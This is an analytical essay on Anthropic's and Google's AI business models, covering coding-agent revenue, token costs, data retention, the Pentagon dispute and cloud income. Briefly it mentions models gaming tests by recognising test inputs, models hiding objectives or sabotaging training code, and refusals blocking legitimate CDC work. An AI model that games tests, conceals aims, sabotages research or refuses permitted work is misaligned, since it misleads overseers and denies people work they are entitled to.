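Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and opened it to the public in mid-2025. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and returns the changes for review. It reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

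That was only about 13% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, since the company took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Claude Code's own sales understate how much Anthropic earns from coding, because Cursor, Copilot and other coding tools also buy Claude through the API.

Cursor and Copilot would not have bought so much access to Claude if it hadn't already been good at coding, so some of that ability came before most of the revenue. Sales therefore can't have been the only reason Anthropic first taught its models to program. But Claude Code came out after developers' demand had become clear, which makes it more likely that sales influenced the product and how much Anthropic invested in it.

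Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check it by running tests. A lab gives the model a piece of software with a known bug and a set of tests that fail because of it. The model tries to fix the bug, say, 16 times, and the computer runs the tests after each attempt. If four attempts pass, training makes the steps in those four more likely. The lab can repeat this with thousands of bugs without paying anyone to read the answers. There is no such test for a legal memo or advice on a family quarrel, so the lab must rely on ratings from people or another model, and those ratings may favor flattery.

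However, code can pass its tests and still be bad. A model can write code that recognises the tests' specific inputs, and tests rarely measure whether other engineers will understand the code.

Coding agents also use many more tokens than chatbots. At each step, the model reads the whole record of the task again, including the files it opened and the output of the commands it ran. If the record starts at B tokens and grows by a tokens at each step, the number of tokens the model reads over n steps is:

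nB + a × n(n − 1)/2

If a model rereads a record that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, it reads 3.45 million tokens over a 50-step task. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so if the model writes 500 tokens at each step, the task costs $14.30. A 100-step task costs $48.60, more than three times as much. A short chat answer at the same prices costs about a cent. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently read, so real bills are lower, but cost still tends to rise faster than the number of steps.

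This made flat fees expensive for Anthropic. Willison, a programmer who pays $100 a month for Claude, estimated that a month's use of Claude Code would have cost about $1,200 at API prices. Anthropic used to sell companies seats that included enough use for a typical working day. It then switched them to a small fee per seat, plus usage charged at API prices. A spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, around the time Anthropic's coding agents became reliably useful.

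Developers also help Anthropic by reporting faults in detail. When Claude Code fails, a developer can usually supply the error message, the failed test and the exact software version, while a person who presses the thumbs-down button in a chat app may supply nothing else. Business contracts often keep customers' code out of training, but Anthropic can still reproduce the faults that customers report. Its own engineers use Claude Code every day, so it also gets detailed complaints that no customer's contract restricts.

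### From code to other work

Willison points out that a coding agent can do anything a person can do by typing commands, which includes a good deal of office work. For that work, the agent needs access to other software and data, such as a company's calendar, sales records or document store. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to such tools and data. Connecting ten AI applications to ten tools could take 100 separate connectors without a standard, but takes only 20 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once.

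Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, three months before the Claude Code preview, so income from Claude Code can't explain why Anthropic made it. Later changes fit the commercial explanation better, because each makes it easier to give Claude longer jobs, which use more tokens. Anthropic added reusable sets of instructions called Skills, and a service that runs customers' agents for $0.08 an hour on top of the charge for tokens. In September 2026 it began merging Cowork, its agent for office tasks, into the ordinary Claude app.

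Anthropic found that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably was doubling about every four months, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). At that rate, AI that can handle one-hour tasks today could handle eight-hour tasks a year from now.

Some of Anthropic's research has no comparable market yet. In September 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. The agents used 210 million tokens, which would cost at most $4,200 at Opus 5.5's prices. Sacra notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed any significant revenue from scientific research. Anthropic may be doing this work to attract future customers such as drug companies, but it is some evidence that the company doesn't pursue only what already sells.

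### AI that helps build its successors

The most important extension of coding agents is to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work has changed. Engineers first wrote code by hand, then used chatbots that supplied short snippets, then agents that edited whole files, and now agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The next stage, which has no date yet, is "closing the loop", when models could build and train their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

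By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from less than 5% before the Claude Code preview, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In Anthropic's tests of how much its models could speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. These figures are Anthropic's own, as repeated by State of Brand, a marketing site.

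Research as a whole has sped up much less. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both statements can be true. If coding takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding were half the work on a project and became eight times faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Much of the remaining work is deciding which experiments to run and waiting for them to finish. Anthropic says the hardest parts for AI are still judging which experiments to run, which it calls research taste, and alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended.

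Improving a model at the coding work customers pay for therefore also helps automate research, as long as a computer can check the work. Making training code run faster, for example, is much like a job a customer might pay for, and the lab can measure success by timing the code. But it may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth choosing, few customers need a model that can choose one well, and being good at selling coding agents gives a lab no special advantage in teaching that skill. Serving customers and doing research can also compete for chips, which Anthropic was short of in 2026.

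In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Rijo explains that the dramatic acceleration Anthropic warned investors about could also trigger extra safety rules.

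Anthropic's coding business gave it the money to pursue this ambition sooner and a product it could use in its own laboratory. But coding revenue probably isn't why Anthropic wants AI that does AI research, since a lab with any source of income could want that. OpenAI was still earning much of its money from consumers when it published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes.

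Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company expects its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives. Customers would help find ordinary faults in a coding agent, but they wouldn't see subtle sabotage in Anthropic's own training code, so the market gives little protection against it.

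### Anthropic's case for business customers

Anthropic's leaders argue that income from businesses gives the company better incentives. The company made part of this case in its pledge against advertising. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has also argued that businesses reward better models more than the public does. A drug company would pay much more for a model whose biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, while most chatbot users wouldn't notice.

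Anthropic's argument for needing so much revenue starts from safety research. Its founders left OpenAI believing that more computing power would keep improving models but wouldn't by itself give them good values. Contrary Research quotes Amodei as saying that "you don't tell the models what their values are" by adding computing power. Anthropic has long held that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so a lab has to build such models to study them, and building them costs a great deal.

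Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, enough to cover just over one day of that spending. Donations and government grants are unlikely to pay for a lab of this size.

The claim that safety researchers need to own a frontier model is the weaker step in the argument. Williams and colleagues ran their experiments on manipulation with a model of 8 billion parameters, which a university can afford. Sharma and colleagues could examine the preference model behind Claude 2 because most of them worked at Anthropic, so access to a lab's training methods mattered more for their study than the model's size. A large model and access to training methods both matter for research on whether a very capable agent would sabotage its developer, and outsiders usually have neither. But governments could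 require labs to give outsiders more access, and then fewer safety researchers would need to work for a company that sells models.

Amodei's point about incentives can also support a criticism of relying on business customers. If they pay more for every improvement in ability, relying on them gives Anthropic a stronger reason to build more capable models quickly. That may be good for a drug company, but it adds to the competition that Anthropic says worries it.

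### The pressure to release and to sell

Anthropic earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). This is the strongest evidence that customers who pay by usage push it to race to release new models. If Anthropic released no new models for six months, every model it sold would be older than those that now earn most of its revenue. Some customers would keep using these older models, but many would move to a rival's newer ones.

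Customers who pay by use can switch providers easily. Many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after each release. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to developers' dislike of several Opus models and partly to a strong release from OpenAI, though some people attribute it to the season. Models that anyone can download trail the best paid ones by only about four months, according to figures Kitson cites from the research institute Epoch AI.

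On Vercel, a platform that lets developers send requests to many models, downloadable models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Developers seem to use cheap models for bulk work and pay Anthropic for the difficult parts. If so, Anthropic's income depends on staying ahead on difficult tasks, which again gives it a reason to release new models quickly.

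Anthropic's bills add to the pressure. By November it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Some contracts allow either side to cancel, but Tully reports that about 70% of the value of the main agreements in the October filing could not be cancelled, so Anthropic owes that money even if customers stop buying.

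A lab in this position will find it expensive to hold a model back for further testing. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious rivals. It has said that it would support an internationally coordinated pause under certain conditions, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most forms of slowing down alone. Competition would make a lone pause costly for a consumer lab too, so Anthropic's reliance on these customers is only part of the cause. Anthropic could still choose to delay a model. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to survive a delay of several months.

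Anthropic also competes with some of its own customers. Claude Code competes directly with Cursor and Copilot, which once supplied nearly a third of Anthropic's revenue. Willison sees this as Anthropic cutting out the middlemen. Cursor has since built its own model on top of one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Each new product can bring Anthropic more revenue per task, but it also gives existing customers a reason to find another supplier.

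Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers, resell its models and offer competing ones (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, so it can't easily leave a partner that both sells its product and supplies the machines it runs on.

Prices are also falling. OpenAI cut one of its main models to a fifth of its former price in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. To keep its revenue level, a seller needs 25% more use after a 20% cut and ten times as much use after a 90% cut. A Morningstar analyst told Kitson's source, the news agency AFP, that even a 90% cut wouldn't shrink total spending if use kept growing at its current pace. That pace can't last indefinitely. As prices fall, Anthropic needs customers to keep finding new work for its agents,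 whether or not each new task is worth doing.

### How customers have responded

Charging by use could tempt a seller to make its agents wasteful. In the example above, the seller earns more than three times as much if its model takes 100 steps to do a 50-step job. Competition limits this, because customers who notice can quickly try a rival's model. The shortage of computing power also limits it, because wasted steps use computing power that Anthropic could sell to someone else. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40% suggests that, for now, it gains more by winning work than by inflating bills.

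Some customers have nevertheless had unpleasant surprises. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeats a consultant's story of an unnamed client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That story is second-hand. A survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultants Bain is better evidence, and it found that 40% had reduced their costs by less than 10% through AI.

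Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in a few months, mostly on Claude Code, while Microsoft began cancelling some of its staff's Claude Code licences, partly to save money. Willison doubts that either case shows much disappointment with Claude Code. Uber had set its budget in 2025, before coding agents became really useful, and Microsoft has a competing product it wants its engineers to use. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these payments were still less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter.

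Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, made the more serious complaint that Claude Code had contributed to about a quarter of Uber's code changes, but he couldn't connect this to a similar increase in useful features for customers. The same difficulty exists in training. A computer can check whether code passes its tests, but neither Anthropic nor Uber has an automatic test for whether the code was worth writing.

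A company can at least measure the cost of each finished task instead of comparing token prices. Suppose each attempt costs *a* in tokens and *r* in employee review time. If the company accepts a share *p* of attempts, each accepted task costs (*a* + *r*)/*p*. The figures below are invented.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $10 | $4 |
| Attempts accepted | 80% | 25% |
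| Tokens per accepted task | $12.50 | $16 |
| Tokens and $20 of review per accepted task | $37.50 | $96 |

The cheap model costs more on both measures, and much more when the company counts its employees' time. This helps explain why customers kept paying Anthropic's prices when cheaper models were available. It also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to make its agents reliable, because a higher acceptance rate lowers the customer's cost even if token prices stay the same.

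But human review is now the largest cost. With the expensive model, a 40% cut in the cost of tokens would save $5 per accepted task. Cutting review from $20 to $5 would save $18.75, not counting the cost of the mistakes reviewers would then miss. As tokens get cheaper, a company that tracks only its cost per task has more reason to check its agents' work less carefully.

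## When business and government customers collide with safety rules

Companies have a commercial reason to want reliable agents, because every failed task costs them money. Other safety rules mainly protect people outside the company that pays for the model. In 2026 Anthropic clashed with customers over three such rules. It stored conversations with its strongest models, enforced limits on what customers could do with Claude, and refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

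### Why Anthropic wanted to store conversations

Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the lab doesn't store their inputs or outputs. Anthropic makes exceptions where the law requires storage or where it needs the text to combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

On 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping all their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule also applies to customers who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Older models stayed on their existing terms.

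According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Some use logins stolen from legitimate companies. Each request can look harmless, so software that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss the attack.

A simple calculation shows how much stored records can add. Suppose that one user in a million is an attacker, and that attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as other people do. If each request is independent evidence, the odds that a user who has made n such requests is an attacker are roughly:

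(1 / 1,000,000) × 2ⁿ

One request raises the odds to two in a million, far too low to justify action. After 20 requests the odds are about even, and after 25 the probability is about 97%. But the lab has to know that the 25 requests belong together, even though they may have come from different accounts over several weeks.

A lab could do this sum with stored classifier scores alone. But the scores cover only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. A lab that has deleted the text can't go back and search it for newly discovered kinds of attack, or read it to check whether an alarm was false.

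### Why banks, hospitals and software firms objected

Anthropic promised never to train on business customers' data without permission, but many customers had other objections. When a company lets a new supplier hold its data, it has to notify its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Strict rules also limit who may see some of the data, such as lawyers' privileged documents, unpublished financial information and reports on drug safety. An Anthropic employee who opened a flagged conversation might read something that most of the customer's own staff are not allowed to see.

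Hospitals have the same difficulty with patients' records. Software firms have often promised their own customers confidentiality, so they can't easily let Anthropic keep the data. Microsoft sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud, but the day after the launch it told its employees not to use the model for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*.

Customers who disliked the data retention rule could go elsewhere. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI had adopted zero retention before Anthropic dropped the rule. Sacra notes that American hosting companies also offered Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with zero retention.

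Anthropic retreated at the end of August, when it launched Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had designed this system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

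The new system wasn't ready, so in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2, released in November. Classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't review the conversations later. It accepted weaker detection for some months to keep or win these customers. This is good evidence that customer pressure affects safety rules, although the pressure came from whole industries rather than one large buyer.

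The permanent system gives up less. It should work well when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen an employee's login, but it is weaker when the customer is the culprit, because the warning then goes to the people it is about. Attacks spread over several companies are also a problem, because each company's records are stored separately and Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether its software can compare them.

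Nobody outside Anthropic can reliably estimate what the rule cost. Mowshowitz cites the prospectus's passage on Fable's retention problem and lists the problem among the causes of slower growth in the third quarter. The rule was in force for two of that quarter's three months, which is consistent with this explanation. But unpopular models, price cuts and OpenAI's new release also held back sales in that period, and Mowshowitz doesn't separate their effects from the rule's.

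### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. That is at least as much as Anthropic's five largest customers each spent on average, and more than its operating loss of $1.26 billion for the period.

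The estimate combines violations of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is meant to prevent real-world harm, with violations of its commercial terms, which also cover other matters. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, require customers to follow its policy on which countries it serves. The 5% to 7% could therefore include a company that used Claude for ordinary office work in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, along with one that used it to write malware. Country rules can also have a security purpose, so even a full list of violations wouldn't divide neatly into safety and commercial ones.

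Sacra gives no split. If safety violations made up a tenth of the total, the customers responsible paid roughly $170 million to $230 million, or roughly $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion if violations made up nine tenths.

The estimate also covers customers rather than harmful uses. The usage policy applies to a customer's users as well as the customer, so a software company may break it because of what a few of its users do. If Anthropic counted all of that company's spending, the total includes much harmless work.

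Even then, closing all of these accounts would cost Anthropic less than the revenue figure suggests. If serving these customers cost half of what they paid, for instance, Anthropic would lose $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion in earnings. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it could use the capacity it took back from violators to serve other customers, or rent less.

Anthropic had already earned this money when it identified the violators, so the figure indicates how much revenue enforcement puts at risk rather than how much Anthropic has given up. A lab that looked less carefully would find fewer violators, report a smaller share, and keep the money from those it missed. Stored conversations make violations easier to find, so a customer who insists on zero retention makes the usage policy harder to enforce.

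Anthropic deserves some credit for looking hard enough to produce such an uncomfortable number. Its reason for publishing the number is less clear, because companies selling shares to the public must legally disclose serious risks.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history.

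Anthropic had already made large allowances for the military. The department used a special version called Claude Gov, and its usage policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans remained throughout, but they existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

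In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

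Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the label typically applied to suppliers from adversaries such as China, and that its use against Anthropic was almost unprecedented.

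### The arguments on each side

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". On this view, elected officials and the law already set the limits of military action, and a private company should not add its own. The Pentagon also considered Anthropic's two limits unnecessary because existing laws and military policies covered the same issues.

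Its other argument was that Anthropic might not be dependable. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, warned in a four-page memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael also complained that Anthropic had suggested the military could call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits.

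In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, makes a more moderate case for the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool their missions depend on.

Anthropic replied that the department could buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Anthropic also showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the department tests each new version before using it. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad.

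Testing is the hardest part of this dispute. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic's own warning to investors that models may learn to hide their objectives supports that argument, but the same is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other system of its kind. The remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic, and at the appeals court hearing in May the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

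The government didn't act as if it really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model.

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to fight them in separate courts.

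| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's order |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Judges refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Washington | Judges upheld the second designation by 2 to 1 |
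| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The first law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

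The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. They also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

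This second ruling matters more for safety work. Anthropic had argued that it had no hidden switch in Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one forever. By that reasoning, training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

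The second designation was still in force in November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

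### What refusing cost, and how others reacted

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. But Anthropic told Lin that the designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if the company lost all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. Most of these customers feared what the government might do to them and weren't objecting to Anthropic's limits on weapons.

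Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Lin's order in March had suspended the broadest measures, so this growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done. After the appeals court's first decision, contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could still use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk explained in April.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. According to Canadian Lawyer, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff. Amodei was an angry competitor at the time, so his remark is poor evidence of what the safeguards could do. Google faced the same demand in any AI contract with the department, because Hegseth's January instruction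 covered every supplier.

Many outsiders took Anthropic's side in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. People who file briefs aren't a representative sample of the public, and the trade groups had their own members to protect. After the September ruling, one of those groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors more uncertain.

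Conviction explains this episode better than the companies' sources of revenue do. Anthropic depended on large organisations but refused one of the most powerful of them, while OpenAI, which still earned more from consumers at the time, accepted the terms. Amodei knew of the threatened designation when he refused, so he knew that Anthropic was risking far more than one contract. Anthropic also had a business reason to refuse, since giving way might have driven out employees who had joined because of its safety mission. The Pentagon's pressure did lead Anthropic to abandon every restriction except the two it cared about most.

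### What customers pay for, tolerate and resist

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had been a customer with demanding safety requirements. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a clearance for top-secret work. In June 2025 Claude received the government's highest cloud security authorization for unclassified data, under the FedRAMP program. For each new model, cloud companies and the department ran security tests and compared the model's answers with those of people and earlier models. Any large buyer wants a system that keeps data secure and behaves predictably, and these checks cover much of that.

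The companies that helped design Anthropic's new safeguards made similar requests. They wanted control over who could see their data, audit logs that record each access, and help with monitoring their own agents. Wells Fargo's representative said the system gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". Anthropic chose which customers to quote in its announcement, so these comments are weaker evidence than an independent survey. The number of banks involved is more persuasive, because their security staff spent time on the design.

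Resistance to prompt injection is another of these measures, because a successful attack on a bank's agent harms the bank and its clients. Labs publish results from tests of this resistance.

Customers have less patience with safeguards that get in the way of their own work. A refusal that might stop a criminal can also obstruct a government scientist with the same question. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to let the agency use the model for its work.

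| Safety measure | Whom it mainly protects | How customers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls, audit logs, customers' own encryption keys | The customer | Banks and other companies asked for them |
| Security vetting and tests of each new model | The customer | The government required them |
| Automated monitoring for misuse and stolen logins | The customer and outsiders | Companies accepted it if they could hold the data |
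| Refusal of dangerous requests | Outsiders | The CDC needed an adjustment when it blocked legitimate work |
| Thirty days of storage at Anthropic | Mostly outsiders | Regulated companies resisted, and Anthropic gave way |
| Limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Outsiders | The Pentagon rejected them and cut Anthropic off |

Labs can recover the cost of the measures in the first two rows mainly through sales they would otherwise lose, because customers refuse to buy a model without them. Anthropic charges nothing extra for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, though customers who store the records themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and their own staff to review the warnings. A lab has no similar way to recover the cost of protecting outsiders, unless a law makes every competitor do the same or a disaster would damage its own business.

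Good engineering can sometimes make a rule that protects outsiders more acceptable to customers. Moving the stored records into the banks' own cloud accounts preserved much of Anthropic's ability to detect attacks. No such compromise was available with the Pentagon, because it and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

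## Google's route through Search, Workspace, Android and Cloud

Google also sells AI to banks and government agencies, but it could lose many of those contracts and still pay for its research. Its parent, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion from July to September 2026 and made an operating profit of $40.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That revenue was about seven and a half times Anthropic's for the same months. Much of Alphabet's revenue came from products that people used long before chatbots, and Google has put its Gemini models into nearly all of them.

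### What Alphabet reports and what it keeps private

| Product | How AI in it earns money | Alphabet's figures, July to September 2026 | What Alphabet leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ads beside ordinary results and AI answers | $63.35 billion, up 12% in a year | How much comes from AI answers |
| Cloud, which includes Workspace | Metered models, rented or purchased chips, office plans | $30.71 billion, up 103% | How much comes from Gemini |
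| Gemini app | Subscriptions | More than 1 billion monthly users | Revenue, paying subscribers and daily users |
| Android and Chrome | They put Gemini in front of people | No separate figure | What this access is worth |

Workspace shows why AI revenue is hard to separate from Google's other revenue. Until January 2025, a common business plan cost $12 a month per employee, or $32 with Gemini as an add-on. Google then included Gemini in the plan and charged everyone $14. Charging everyone the extra $2 brings in more than selling the $20 add-on if fewer than a tenth of customers would have bought it. But companies pay the extra $2 even if their staff never open Gemini, so the income is weak evidence of whether customers find the AI useful.

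Android and Chrome give Google an audience that its rivals have to win or pay for. In December 2025, 87.4% of the Gemini app's mobile users were on Android, according to Cohen and colleagues. But only 17% of its monthly users opened it on an average day, a lower share than for ChatGPT or Claude. Claude's app also earned 61% more than Gemini's, despite having far fewer users.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app had 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025 and passed a billion a year later. Rijo also cites the measurement company Comscore, which estimated that Gemini received 30% of Americans' prompts to seven assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January. Comscore didn't say how many people it tracked.

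Google's AI income is easiest to see in Cloud. Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, and that increase accounts for about four fifths of the growth in Alphabet's total operating profit. Part of the increase came from TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud business, called sales of TPU systems, which include networking, storage and software as well as the chips, "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google also earns money when Anthropic, a competitor, grows, because Anthropic rents Google's computers and sells Claude through Google's cloud.

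Google had also signed cloud contracts worth $567.7 billion that it had yet to fulfil. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that $16.8 billion of this, only 3%, was a contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. As a part-owner, Google bears some of this customer's costs.

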